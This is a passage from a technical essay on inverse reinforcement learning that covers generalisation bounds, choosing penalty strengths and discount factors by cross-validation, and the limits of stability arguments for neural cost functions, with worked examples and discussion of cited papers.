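So 50 demonstrations are not enough even for a single weight, and five weights need more than 7,000. With one weight, the most favourable curvature and 300 demonstrations, the theorem limits the excess loss to about 0.009. The rate is excellent once it applies. (The requirement is sufficient, not necessary. A fit to 50 demonstrations may be just as good, but this theorem doesn't show it.)

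Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that holds for any n. It replaces 1/κ with a factor that grows with the radius of the ball and with 1/η. With one weight, a radius of 2, the most favourable curvature and n = 50, this factor is 80 and the bound is 3.8, which is above the loss of 1.39 at θ = 0.

The fast rate for the error in the weights is the best possible in the deterministic, soft-optimal case. Even an analyst who knows the expert's weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood can't guarantee a squared error below the order of ηd/n in the curvature-weighted norm. With random transitions, a better rate may be possible, because maximum likelihood has effective dimension d (ηd in the units used here) whatever the dynamics. But its objective may not be convex, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm attains the better rate.

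An analyst can use the fast-rate bound on the excess loss to judge how much more data would improve the fit, but still needs the direct bound or a held-out estimate for the expected loss itself. Adding the excess-loss bound to the training loss would be wrong, because the loss of θ⋆ is also unknown and any estimate of it from n demonstrations has an error of order 1/√n.

Both the fast rate and the stability bounds assume independent demonstrations. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) study an expert observed as one continuing Markov chain, as when an analyst has a single long recording. They first estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then solve a least-squares problem for the reward function. Their high-probability bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated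 and true policies uses covering numbers, which count the policies needed to approximate every policy in the class. The bound therefore depends on the size of the class, a dependence that stability bounds avoid.

### An expert who makes no mistakes

A different assumption gives a rate of 1/n without curvature. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who sees a context and always picks the action with the highest linear score, and it assumes that this action is unique. The loss, which is ℓ with η = 0, is the best available score minus the action's score.

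With no noise, at least one set of weights makes every demonstrated action optimal. There are usually many such sets, and the learner picks the one that minimises some convex function. (The weights θ = 0 would qualify trivially, since every action is optimal when all scores are zero, so a normalisation excludes them.) With probability at least 1 − δ, and provided that n > 2(d + log(1/δ)), the chance that the expert's action in a new context is *not* optimal under the learned weights is at most

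(2/n)(d + log(1/δ))

The proof treats each demonstration as a constraint on the weights and uses a 2008 result by Campi and Garatti on scenario programs, which are convex problems with random constraints. In d dimensions, at most d of the constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others does not change it.

If we fit n + 1 demonstrations and then leave out one that is not among the d, the solution doesn't change, so it still makes the missing action optimal. At most d of the n + 1 leave-one-out tests can therefore fail. Since the leave-one-out error is unbiased for a fit to n demonstrations, the average probability of a mismatch on a new context is at most d/(n + 1). Here, most demonstrations have no effect on the fit when removed individually, whereas under a squared penalty each has a small effect.

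With five weights and 50 demonstrations, the average probability of a mismatch is at most 9.8%. The bound that holds for 95% of datasets is 32% from the simple formula and about 17% from the exact binomial expression it is derived from. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give a more general theorem about procedures whose output depends on only k of the data points. The theorem is based on how well the output reveals which points the procedure used. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a perfect fit to the training data, it limits the average expected loss to 3k log(2n)/n. For k = 5 and n = 50 that is 1.38, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. The scenario argument avoids the logarithm by using convexity.

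A demonstrated action can be optimal under the learned weights without being the only optimal action. Fatemi and colleagues give an example with two contexts in which the expert's action has two components, and the first is the same in both contexts. Weights that score only this first component make every demonstrated action optimal, along with a line of other actions. The mismatch probability is zero, yet the learned weights don't predict the second component at all. To prevent this, Fatemi and colleagues require the demonstrated action to beat each alternative by a margin proportional to the distance between their features. If weights with such margins exist, as they always do when each context offers finitely many actions, the same bound applies to the stronger event that the expert's action is the unique best action under the learned weights.

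They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order than (d + log(1/δ))/n on every problem of this kind. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, the mismatch fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the method with margins had the lowest error throughout.

Their theorem covers single choices, but under deterministic dynamics we can treat a whole trajectory as one action and its starting state as the context. The theorem then bounds the probability that the expert's next trajectory is suboptimal anywhere along its length. This doesn't work with random transitions, because the expert chooses a policy and the recording shows only one of its possible outcomes.

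The requirement of zero noise is harder to meet. The driver who took the +1 route on eight trips out of ten faced the same choice each time. A positive weight makes the other two trips suboptimal and a negative weight makes the eight suboptimal, so no nonzero weight is consistent with the data. One exception in a thousand trips would have had the same effect. Fatemi and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations to future work.

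## Choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation

The earlier comparison with fixed weights gave a trade-off for λ: the penalty costs at most (λ/2)‖θ⋆‖² and the sampling noise at most tr(Σ)/(λn), where θ⋆ now stands for the weights with the smallest expected loss. The sum is smallest at

λ = √(2 tr(Σ)/n) / ‖θ⋆‖

An analyst can't evaluate this formula without knowing ‖θ⋆‖, and even with the right value it usually gives too strong a penalty. For the driver who uses the +1 route on 80% of trips, θ⋆ = 0.693 and the variance is 0.64, so the formula gives λ ≈ 0.52 for ten trips. Listing all the possible datasets, as we did for the leave-one-out error, gives an average expected loss of 0.541 at λ = 0.5. The lowest average is 0.533, at λ ≈ 0.2.

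The recommendation is too high because both terms in the sum are worst cases. The expected loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift away from θ⋆ costs an amount proportional to the *square* of the shift. Suppose for simplicity that J⋆ has the same curvature h in every direction. To leading order, the average amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum is

h (λ²‖θ⋆‖² + tr(Σ)/n) / (2(h + λ)²)

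and this is smallest at λ = tr(Σ)/(nh‖θ⋆‖²). For the driver that is 0.21, close to the true optimum.

This λ shrinks like 1/n, while the worst-case λ shrinks like 1/√n. For 1,000 trips they are 0.002 and 0.05. A penalty of order 1/√n still makes sense for an analyst who has to allow for a direction whose curvature h is about as small as λ, because setting h = λ in the formula above gives (1/8)(λ‖θ⋆‖² + tr(Σ)/(λn)), which has the same form as the original sum.

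In practice, then, the best λ is often far smaller than the stability bounds can handle, since the 2002 bound already fails at order 1/√n. (The direct bound on the average features still works, because it uses the norm of the fitted weights, which settles near ‖θ⋆‖.)

### Running the grid

Cross-validation estimates the best λ and does not require θ⋆, Σ or the curvature. The analyst fixes a grid of λ values, usually evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and computes the leave-one-out error for each. K-fold cross-validation requires less computation. It divides the demonstrations into k groups, leaves out one group at a time and fits to the rest. With either method, the analyst then takes the λ with the lowest error, refits to all n demonstrations, and reports the grid and the whole error curve.

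Extending the grid upwards eventually stops being useful. The weights have norm at most 2B/λ, so no loss can differ from its value at θ = 0 by more than 4B²/λ. With B = 1 and λ = 100, every loss is within 0.04 of the value it would have if the fit ignored the data. The lower end is harder to set. If the lowest error falls at the smallest λ, the analyst should try weaker penalties too.

Every λ should be tested on the same groups, so that an unusual trip affects all the candidates alike. As with leave-one-out, all the data from one trip or one person should stay in the same group. With five groups, each fit uses 80% of the demonstrations, and the best λ is up to 25% higher than for the full set, which is less than the usual spacing of the grid.

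For 50 demonstrations and ten values of λ, leave-one-out takes 500 fits and five-fold cross-validation takes 50. The one-fit shortcut takes ten fits and ten Hessians, but it underestimates the error at small λ and so favours penalties that are too weak. Exact refits around the apparent minimum are therefore worth doing.

Losses at different values of λ are directly comparable because λ doesn't appear in ℓ. Lowering the entropy temperature η, however, shrinks all the losses, including that of θ = 0, so cross-validation can select a smaller η even if predictions don't improve. With deterministic dynamics, dividing the loss by η gives the negative log-likelihood, which is comparable across values of η. Losses at different discount factors aren't directly comparable either, because the discount factor changes the feature totals.

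### Why the winning error is too low

Each error on the cross-validation curve is a noisy estimate. The lowest is probably low partly by chance, so on average it underestimates the true error, even if every estimate on the curve is unbiased.

We can compute the size of this effect exactly for the ten trips. Suppose the driver's true share is 80% and we choose λ from 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table shows which λ minimises the leave-one-out error for each possible dataset, and compares the result with using λ = 0.3 every time.

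| +1 trips out of ten | Probability | λ selected | Its leave-one-out error | Its expected loss | Expected loss at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.907 | 0.515 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.3 | 0.411 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 7 | 20.1% | 1 | 0.682 | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 1 | 0.733 | 0.638 | 0.612 |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | mostly 1 | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
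| Average | | | 0.515 | 0.586 | 0.534 |

The lowest cross-validation error averages 0.515, but the selected fit has an average expected loss of 0.586, so the error is too low by 0.071 on average. At a fixed λ of 0.3, the leave-one-out error averages 0.536, which is slightly too high, consistent with the theorem about n − 1 demonstrations.

Choosing λ by leave-one-out also gives a higher average expected loss here than any of the five fixed values, which give 0.575, 0.556, 0.538, 0.534 and 0.563. When a dataset has ten, seven or six +1 trips, which happens with probability 40%, leave-one-out picks the worst λ in the grid for that dataset.

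This happens because a sample that looks more consistent than the driver really is makes a weak penalty look good just when a strong one would help most. An erratic sample has the opposite effect. In the extreme case, where all ten trips in the sample are +1, the leave-one-out error keeps falling as λ goes to zero, so the minimum is at the lower end of any grid. That case alone accounts for about four fifths of how much worse cross-validation does than a fixed λ = 0.3.

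This example is unusually hard because it has only ten trips and one weight. With 100 trips, the probability that this driver never takes the other route is about 2 in 10 billion. With many weights, a single λ has to suit many directions, and the effects of lucky and unlucky samples in different directions should partly cancel.

### Paying for the choice

The stability bounds hold for a λ fixed in advance. To use one after a search over m values, the analyst can give each value δ/m of the permitted failure probability δ. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, including the one for the selected value. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ) in each bound. At δ = 0.05, the square root of that term grows by 24% for five values and 41% for 20. In the example with 50 demonstrations, searching over five values raises the slack at λ = 1 only from 3.7 to 4.5, but the bound was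 already useless before the search.

In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) study a related problem, choosing among C classes of reward function with different features. Their guarantee contains log(4(C + 1)/δ), so adding more classes weakens it only slightly. Structural risk minimisation scores each class by its training error plus a penalty for its complexity, and picks the class with the lowest total. It needs only one fit per class and no held-out data.

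Qu and colleagues use a different training error from ℓ. If the expert's policy is optimal for a reward function, then changing the policy's parameters slightly doesn't change its expected return. So they estimate the gradient of the return from each trajectory and look for the reward function that makes these gradients small. Their complexity penalty uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs. The penalty shrinks like 1/√n, so it favours simple classes more strongly when the dataset is small.

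The test used a linear control problem with 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps and five nested classes of polynomial features. The third class was the smallest that contained the true reward function. It had the lowest total score averaged over 50 trials, though in occasional trials one of the two smaller classes scored lowest. This is encouraging, but the problem is easy, with plenty of data and candidate classes that include the true reward function. The criterion also partly favours low noise, because a gradient estimated from one trajectory is noisy and so has a positive average length even under the true reward function.

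The direct bound on the average features needs no such correction, however many values of λ the analyst tries.

*Nested cross-validation* corrects the estimate instead of the bound. An outer loop leaves out one demonstration, and an inner loop repeats the entire search for λ on the others. The theorem about exchangeable demonstrations applies to "choose λ, then fit" as well as to a plain fit, so the outer error is an unbiased estimate of the whole procedure's error with n − 1 demonstrations. For 50 demonstrations and ten values of λ, this takes 24,550 fits with leave-one-out in both loops and 255 with five groups in both. It doesn't help when the sample is ten +1 trips, because the outer error would still be 0.011.

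The simplest remedy is a test set that the analyst uses once, after all choices are final. It gives an unbiased error estimate for the weights fitted to the other demonstrations, but leaves fewer demonstrations for fitting. At fixed weights θ̂, the loss varies over a range of at most 2B‖θ̂‖, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average over m test demonstrations. With ten of the 50 demonstrations in the test set and 95% confidence, the inequality adds 0.77 B‖θ̂‖ to the average test loss. The direct bound adds 0.49 B‖θ̂‖ to the training loss and leaves all 50 demonstrations available for fitting. A test set would need about half the data to get a term that small.

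### Choosing a horizon by cross-validation

The most relevant experiments on cross-validation in inverse reinforcement learning tune the discount factor rather than the penalty strength. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) finds that fitting a reward function with a smaller discount factor than the expert's often brings the resulting policy closer to the expert's.

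The experiments used four tasks in two kinds of grid world. In the first kind, the rewards were at randomly placed goals, with four goals on a 10 × 10 grid or six on a 15 × 15 grid. In the second, the rewards depended either linearly or nonlinearly on nearby coloured objects. Each task had ten random environments, and the expert's discount factor was 0.99. For each environment, 20 discount factors were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.99. With each one, a reward function was fitted to 80% of the recorded state–action pairs and tested on the other 20% by counting the states where the learned policy took a different action from the expert.

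Xu and colleagues compared the selected discount factor with the choice of an "oracle" that fitted to all the pairs and picked the discount factor with the fewest mistakes over the whole grid. The difference in mistakes was close to zero on all four tasks, and the selected discount factor consistently did better than 0.99. They found the same pattern with both algorithms they used, a linear program and a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that uses a horizon in steps instead of a discount factor.

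With limited data, the number of mistakes was generally U-shaped in the discount factor. As the amount of data increased, the best value started high, fell sharply and then rose again. The proposed explanation is that with very few state-action pairs, the main difficulty is guessing what the expert does in unvisited states, and looking far ahead helps with that. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting becomes the bigger problem, but it fades as more data arrives.

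This is good evidence that held-out mistakes can tune a setting that controls overfitting, but there are reasons not to lean on it too heavily for choosing λ:

- They split the data by state–action pair instead of by trajectory. A pair from a state that the expert visited twice can end up in both parts, and with a deterministic expert the two copies are identical.
- A uniform draw puts only about two of the 20 candidates above 0.9, so the search hardly covers horizons longer than ten steps.
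- In the maximum entropy experiments, they generated new expert trajectories for each candidate horizon, with the total number of demonstrated states held constant. An analyst with a fixed set of recordings can't do that.

Their theorem bounds the largest difference in value, over all states, between the expert's policy and the learned one. With N pairs, a true discount factor γ₀, a chosen one γ and rewards between 0 and R, the bound is

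(2R/(1 − γ)²) √(log(|S||Π|/(2δ))/(2N)) + (γ₀ − γ)R/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ. The first term grows with γ and the second shrinks, so some intermediate value is best. The argument counts policies and makes no use of the stability of the fitted reward function.

The bound explains the direction of the effect at best. For a 10 × 10 grid with γ₀ = 0.99, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, it never falls below about 99% of the largest possible difference, even with |Π| = 1. The value of |Π| also depends on which reward functions are allowed. Xu and colleagues prove that |Π| = 1 at γ = 0, which requires every reward function in their class to favour the same immediate action in a given state. If different reward functions could favour different actions, every deterministic policy would already be possible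 at γ = 0.

The proof has a more serious problem. The main text gives an estimation error proportional to 1/√N, but the appendix derives a threshold proportional to √N and argues that this is harmless because large errors become less likely. At a fixed confidence level, that bound gets worse with more data. The bounded quantity is also nonzero only where the estimated policy takes an action that the expert never takes. The estimated policy copies the expert in visited states and is blank elsewhere, so with a deterministic expert the quantity is always zero. The remaining result is only that *some* reward function consistent with the data is close to the true one, and an algorithm may well pick another, as the paper acknowledges. I would trust the experiments more than the theorem.

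Stability gives a simpler argument for the same effect. If each step's features have norm at most b, a discounted total has norm at most b/(1 − γ), and the stability constant satisfies

β ≤ 4b²/((1 − γ)²λn)

Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides this bound by 100. As with averaging the features over a trip, part of the gain is equivalent to strengthening the penalty, so an analyst who tunes both γ and λ should search over pairs of values.

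### Sweeps of λ, and penalties towards a prior guess

Gleave and Habryka (2018) ran an early sweep of λ itself in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had many demonstrations of some tasks and very few of a new one. Their penalty, (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖², pulls each task's weights towards the mean θ̄ of all the tasks' weights instead of towards zero.

The test used a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, and three tasks whose reward functions favoured gold, silver or both. Two of the tasks had 1,000 demonstrations each, and the third had between one and 100. The algorithm had no access to the cell types, so it had to learn a separate reward for each cell. A penalty of 0.1 gave a higher average return than 0.01 or 1 and varied less over five random seeds. With few demonstrations, the weakest penalty gave erratic results, as expected. The strongest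 did too, and Gleave and Habryka suspect that it made the result depend too much on the other tasks' demonstrations. After about 20 demonstrations, all three penalties gave near-optimal returns, while fitting the third task alone took 50 or more even in the best run.

They judged the values of λ by return under the true reward function, which an analyst with real demonstrations doesn't have. They also used the winning value for their main results on the same grid, which makes those results slightly optimistic. This bias can't have mattered much, because there were only three candidates and the advantage was so large.

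The earlier derivations also hold for any fixed centre θ₀. The stability bound is still 4B²/(λn), because the centre cancels when we subtract the two optimality conditions, and the penalty's contribution to the error bound becomes (λ/2)‖θ⋆ − θ₀‖². The λ that minimises the worst-case bound is then of order B/(‖θ⋆ − θ₀‖√n), so the penalty should be stronger when θ₀ is closer to θ⋆. Here the centre comes from other tasks, so the fit also depends on their demonstrations, and this bound does not account for changes in them.

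Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, minimise α‖c − ĉ‖² plus the amount by which the expert's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost under c, where ĉ is a prior guess at the cost c. This is the objective used here with η = 0, λ = 2α, a separate weight for each state and action, and the penalty centred at ĉ.

In one example, a shop decides how much stock to order. The true costs were 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and the selling price was 15. The expert behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. With a prior guess of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price, and α = 0.1, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. Its policy differed from the optimal one only at the five highest stock levels. A second test used the true costs as the prior guess. The learned costs approached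 the truth as α increased, as expected, because a larger α pulls them towards the prior guess. In a grid world where the prior guess contained half of the obstacles and half of the goals, moderate values of α showed the obstacles more clearly, but when α was too large the method missed obstacles that seldom appeared in the demonstrations.

Junca and Leiva describe how to select the penalty strength α as an open challenge, and cross-validation would solve only part of it. They assume unlimited samples of the expert's behaviour, so α controls how far to trust an expert who makes systematic mistakes rather than protecting against a small dataset. Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert and contain the same mistakes, so cross-validation would select the α that best predicts the expert's behaviour, including mistakes such as a shopkeeper keeping too little stock.

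### What the figure estimates

When λ = 0.1 and eight of ten observed trips are +1, the leave-one-out error is 0.604 regardless of the driver's true share of +1 trips. The expected loss of the fitted weight is 0.62 if that share is 70%, 0.50 if it is 80%, and 0.38 if it is 90%.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, argue against reading a figure like 0.604 as an estimate of whichever of these is correct. They prove for ordinary least squares that cross-validation is better understood as an estimate of the average error over all the datasets the source might have produced than of the error of the model fitted to this dataset.

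The ten-trip example shows the same pattern. With a true share of 80% and λ = 0.1, the leave-one-out error and the expected loss nearly agree on average, but their correlation across the possible datasets is about −0.01. An unusually high leave-one-out error on one dataset therefore has almost no linear relationship with how bad the fit to that dataset is. The leave-one-out error is also about four times as variable as the expected loss, with a standard deviation of 0.21 against 0.05.

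An analyst can use the cross-validated figure to judge how well the procedure works for drivers like this one. To judge the particular weights they will use, they need the direct bound or a test set. If they use a test set, they must keep the weights that were fitted without the test data.

### Confidence intervals

The usual interval takes the standard deviation of the n held-out losses, divides it by √n, and goes 1.96 of these standard errors either side of the mean. For eight +1 trips and λ = 0.1, that gives 0.604 ± 0.41. The formula ignores the overlap between refits. Bates and colleagues show that the resulting intervals can be much too narrow, and propose a nested scheme that estimates the variance directly. (It shares a name with the nested search for λ but has a different purpose.)

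Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020) prove in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that intervals of the usual kind are nevertheless correct in large samples if the fit is stable enough. These intervals are for the average expected loss of the refits. The stability condition uses the difference between a refit's loss on a new demonstration and that refit's expected loss. When one training demonstration is replaced, the mean squared change in this difference must be small compared with σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the loss.

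We can check the condition for ℓ. The difference between the loss on a demonstration τ and the expected loss is ⟨θ̂, φ_E − φ(τ)⟩, since J⋆ cancels again. Replacing a demonstration moves the weights by at most 2B/(λn), so the mean square change is at most 4B⁴/(λ²n²). For a fixed λ, this bound shrinks like 1/n², which is fast enough. If λ also shrinks, the argument works only if λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, though curvature can play the role of λ, as before. The condition also fails if σ² is zero, as it is when θ̂ = 0.

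For the two routes with λ = 0.1 and θ̂ = 0.604, the worst-case argument holds only if n is well above 1,700. With ten trips, the nominal 95% interval for this dataset's expected loss contains it 78% of the time. It misses most often when all ten trips took the +1 route, because the ten held-out losses are then identical and the interval has zero width.

Lei's stability-based account of cross-validation covers comparing candidates as well as estimating the error of a single one. The useful quantity for comparing two values of λ is the difference between their losses on the same held-out trip, because much of the random variation between trips affects both losses. When the two fits are similar, this difference has a small variance. The refits must then be even more stable, because the stability condition compares their instability with that variance.

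With eight +1 trips, the five errors in the grid run from 0.585 to 0.635. Setting θ = 0 gives a loss of 0.693 on every trip, and the lowest error in the grid is 0.108 below that, with a standard error of 0.16. A common rule in statistics is to take the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Here it would select an infinite penalty, which makes θ = 0 whatever the data.

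## Neural cost functions, adversarial training and inexact planning

The stability bound β ≤ 4B²/(λn) assumes that the optimiser reaches the exact minimum, the planner computes J⋆ exactly, the dynamics are known, and the reward is linear in its weights. Imitation learning with neural networks usually violates all four assumptions.

### Stopping short of the minimum

Suppose the optimiser returns weights θ̃ whose penalised loss is within ε of the minimum. The objective is λ-strongly convex, so (λ/2)‖θ̃ − θ̂‖² ≤ ε and the weights are off by at most √(2ε/λ). The full fit and the refit can be off in opposite directions, and the loss changes by at most 2B per unit of movement. Inexact optimisation therefore adds at most

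4B√(2ε/λ)

to β. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 this is 0.57, while the bound for an exact fit to 1,000 demonstrations is 0.04. To keep the extra term below the original bound, ε must be at most B²/(2λn²), which is 0.000005 here.

An analyst doesn't know ε, but can compute g = λθ̃ − φ̂ + φ(π̃), where π̃ is the soft-optimal policy for θ̃, to measure how far θ̃ is from satisfying the optimality condition. Strong convexity limits the error in the weights to ‖g‖/λ, so the extra term is at most 4B‖g‖/λ. This term stays below the original bound if ‖g‖ ≤ B/n, so the optimiser has to get the average features right to within about the influence of one demonstration.

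These terms allow for unrelated errors in the two fits, but two runs of the same optimiser from the same starting point make similar errors. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tracks the distance between two such runs, on datasets that differ in one example, with a recursion of the form

distance after a step ≤ a × distance before it + b

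where b is the direct effect of the differing example and a describes how the step stretches or shrinks an existing difference. For gradient descent on the penalised loss with a small enough step size α, a = 1 − αλ and b = 2αB/n. After T steps from a common start, the weights differ by at most

(2B/(λn)) (1 − (1 − αλ)^T)

This never exceeds 2B/(λn), the limit for exact fits, so stopping plain gradient descent early does not reduce stability if every refit is stopped in the same way. The extra term is needed when the starting point is random, the planner is noisy, or the stopping rule depends on the data.

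### Early stopping instead of a penalty

Without a penalty, a = 1. The difference then grows by at most 2αB/n per step, which gives

β ≤ 4B²αT/n

The product αT replaces 1/λ. Hardt, Recht and Singer made this kind of argument for stochastic gradient descent in 2016, and it explains how a method with no explicit penalty can still be stable. The step size must be at most 2η/B², because the curvature of J⋆ can reach B²/η.

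In the two-route example, suppose nine of the ten trips took the +1 route and λ = 0. Leaving out the one exception makes the exact fitted weight infinite. After ten gradient steps of size 1 from θ = 0, the weight is 1.09 with the exception and 1.91 without it, a difference of 0.81, while the bound is 2. After 1,000 steps the weights are 1.10 and 4.15. The fit becomes less stable with more steps, but much more slowly than the bound allows.

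### An approximate planner

Nobody can compute J⋆ exactly for a large problem. A policy learner returns a policy π̃ whose entropy-regularised return is below J⋆ by an unknown amount e. If training has converged, so that the weights satisfy λθ̃ = φ̂ − φ(π̃), the penalised loss at θ̃ is within e of its minimum, because the return of any fixed policy is a lower bound on J⋆ that is linear in θ. The stability bound therefore applies with ε = e.

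Planner error also lowers the reported loss, because π̃ earns less than the best policy. The computed loss is too low by e on every demonstration, including the held-out ones. If the planner falls short by a similar amount in every refit, the leave-one-out error is too low by about that amount, and the bias can't be detected from the spread of the held-out losses.

Many algorithms don't try to solve the planning problem for each set of weights. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) alternate one update of the reward with one improvement of the policy. They prove that this reaches an approximate stationary point in finite time, even when the reward is nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, such a point need not be close to the global minimum, so the guarantee gives no value of ε for the formula above.

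### A wrong model of the world

Leaving out demonstrations tests the fit under one model of the dynamics. If that model is wrong, every refit uses the same wrong model.

Suppose the feature is +1 for arriving on time and −1 for arriving late. The motorway is always on time, and the side road is on time on half of all days. The driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips, so the average feature is 0.8. The analyst uses an old traffic model in which the side road is on time on 90% of days. Under that model, a driver who always takes the side road would also have an average feature of 0.8, so the analyst could not tell the two drivers apart by this average.

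With η = 1, λ = 0.1 and many trips, the fitted weight is −0.91, which implies that the driver prefers to be late. The leave-one-out error settles at 0.61, below the 0.69 obtained with θ = 0. Under the true dynamics, however, this weight has an expected loss of 1.07, which is much worse than ignoring the data.

A different check does catch this error. If the model is right, the expected loss should equal η times the expected negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, because luck averages out. Here the held-out negative log-likelihood is 0.75, not 0.61. Zeng and colleagues show that the corresponding gap in a discounted problem is the difference between the average value of the next state under the true dynamics and under the model, averaged over the states and actions the expert visits. With enough held-out trips, a persistent gap between the two figures is evidence that the model is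 wrong.

The comparison can't reveal errors about actions the expert never takes. If the driver had used the motorway every time, the fitted weight would be 1.63 under the correct model of the side road and 0.91 under the old one, but the two held-out figures would agree in both cases.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most a constant times the model's average error on the pairs that the expert visits, and they present it as an advantage that the model needn't be accurate elsewhere. Their guarantee concerns how well the learned reward predicts the expert when planning uses the *estimated* model. It doesn't show that the reward is close to the one that the true dynamics would have produced, as the example of the driver who never leaves the motorway illustrates. Their method also penalises states and actions where the model is uncertain, which discourages the policy from exploiting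 the model's mistakes, but every refit shares that penalty too.

If the analyst estimates the dynamics from the same demonstrations and repeats the estimation in each refit, leaving out one demonstration shows some of the uncertainty in the dynamics. The stability bound then needs two more terms. If the new model changes the average features of the soft-optimal policy by at most k at any fixed weights, the limit on the change in weights rises from 2B/(λn) to (2B/n + k)/λ. J⋆ also changes, which alters the loss directly. When one demonstration contains the only observation of some transition, k can be large however many other demonstrations there are.

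Maximum likelihood scores only the expert's choices, so it avoids the misleading figure of 0.61. But its objective can be nonconvex when transitions are random, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-step example. The stability proof then fails, because the term we dropped for being non-negative may be negative. If the downward curvature never exceeds some ρ, a penalty with λ > ρ still gives a bound of the same form, with λ − ρ in the denominator. With a weaker penalty, removing one demonstration can make a distant minimum the lowest one.

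### Why weight decay doesn't stabilise a network

Weight decay is the squared penalty on all the weights of a neural network. This penalty is strongly convex in the weights, but the loss is no longer convex in them, so the sum of the two need not be convex.

Replacing the single weight θ in the original two-route example with a product of two weights, uv, gives a two-layer network with one unit per layer. Among all pairs with the same product, weight decay favours the pair with equal magnitudes, whose penalty is λ|uv|. Weight decay therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the reward. An L1 penalty of 0.1 left the weather example without any minimum when one trip in ten was wet, and a two-layer network with weight decay would fail there in the same way.

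A third layer makes the reward weight uvw and the effective penalty 1.5λ|θ|^(2/3), which isn't convex. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 trips, of which 677 took the +1 route, the best fit is θ = 0. Leaving out one −1 trip makes the best fit jump to 0.18, which raises the loss on a −1 trip by 0.20. For the original one-weight fit, the bound on any such change in loss is 0.04. For every large n, some dataset lies close enough to the threshold for one removal to cross it, so the uniform stability constant of this network doesn't shrink to zero as n grows.

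These statements concern the exact global minimum, which a gradient method may not find. With the same 677 trips, gradient descent can settle at 0 or near 0.18, depending on its starting weights. Any stability guarantee for a network must therefore account for the training procedure.

In the recursion for gradient descent, a nonconvex loss can enlarge existing differences. If its gradient changes at rate at most s, a can be as large as 1 + αs, and the bound grows exponentially with sαT. At sαT = 10, it is about 2,200 times the convex bound. Steps that shrink over time limit this growth, but the guarantee then depends on a schedule that people rarely use. The smoothness assumption also fails for rectified linear units, the common activation max(z, 0), because their slope jumps at zero.

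A model can perform well on new data even if its stability bound is large. Katende sketches a proof that, in some cases of overparameterised linear regression, a model fits the training data exactly and predicts well, yet replacing one example changes some predictions by a fixed amount. Good held-out performance is therefore not evidence of uniform stability.

### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) trains neural cost functions for robots with unknown dynamics, a setting where these problems occur together. In its simulations, the cost networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and were fitted to 20 to 32 demonstrations. The method replaces J⋆ with the logarithm of a partition function, which sums exp(−cost) over all trajectories. It estimates this sum from trajectories the robot has tried, weighted to correct for how the robot chose them. Policy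 search runs alongside the cost updates, so that later samples come from regions where the current cost is low.

The computed loss is biased downwards because the logarithm of an average of random samples is, in expectation, below the logarithm of the true average. The bias can be severe. If the samples include no trajectories like the demonstrations, the network can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without affecting the estimated partition function. Finn and colleagues report that the objective frequently became unbounded in this way when they used small batches, and they fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

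They thought penalising a network's weights was often not enough, because different weights can have very different effects on the cost. Their penalties instead act on the cost's values along a trajectory. One discourages sudden changes in the cost's slope over time. The other is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the robot approaches the goal, although the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. Both are convex in the cost values, but neither is strongly convex, because a cost that falls at a constant rate incurs no penalty, whatever the rate. The penalties also leave the cost unconstrained away from the demonstrations and samples.

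In tests on a real robot pouring almonds into a cup, the policy trained together with the cost function succeeded in 84.7% of attempts. When the researchers kept only the learned cost and optimised a new policy for it, success fell to 34%. On an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both policies succeeded every time. The researchers concluded that for complex motions the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally.

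Leave-one-out would be awkward here. The demonstrations initialise the controller, supply some of the partition function samples, determine the Gaussian used to weight those samples, and train the visual features in the pouring task. A left-out demonstration has to be removed from all four. The dish task also used 90 robot trials to learn one cost function from 25 to 30 demonstrations, so refitting once for each left-out demonstration would need well over 2,000 trials. Leaving out one fifth of the demonstrations at a time would need 450.

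### Adversarial training

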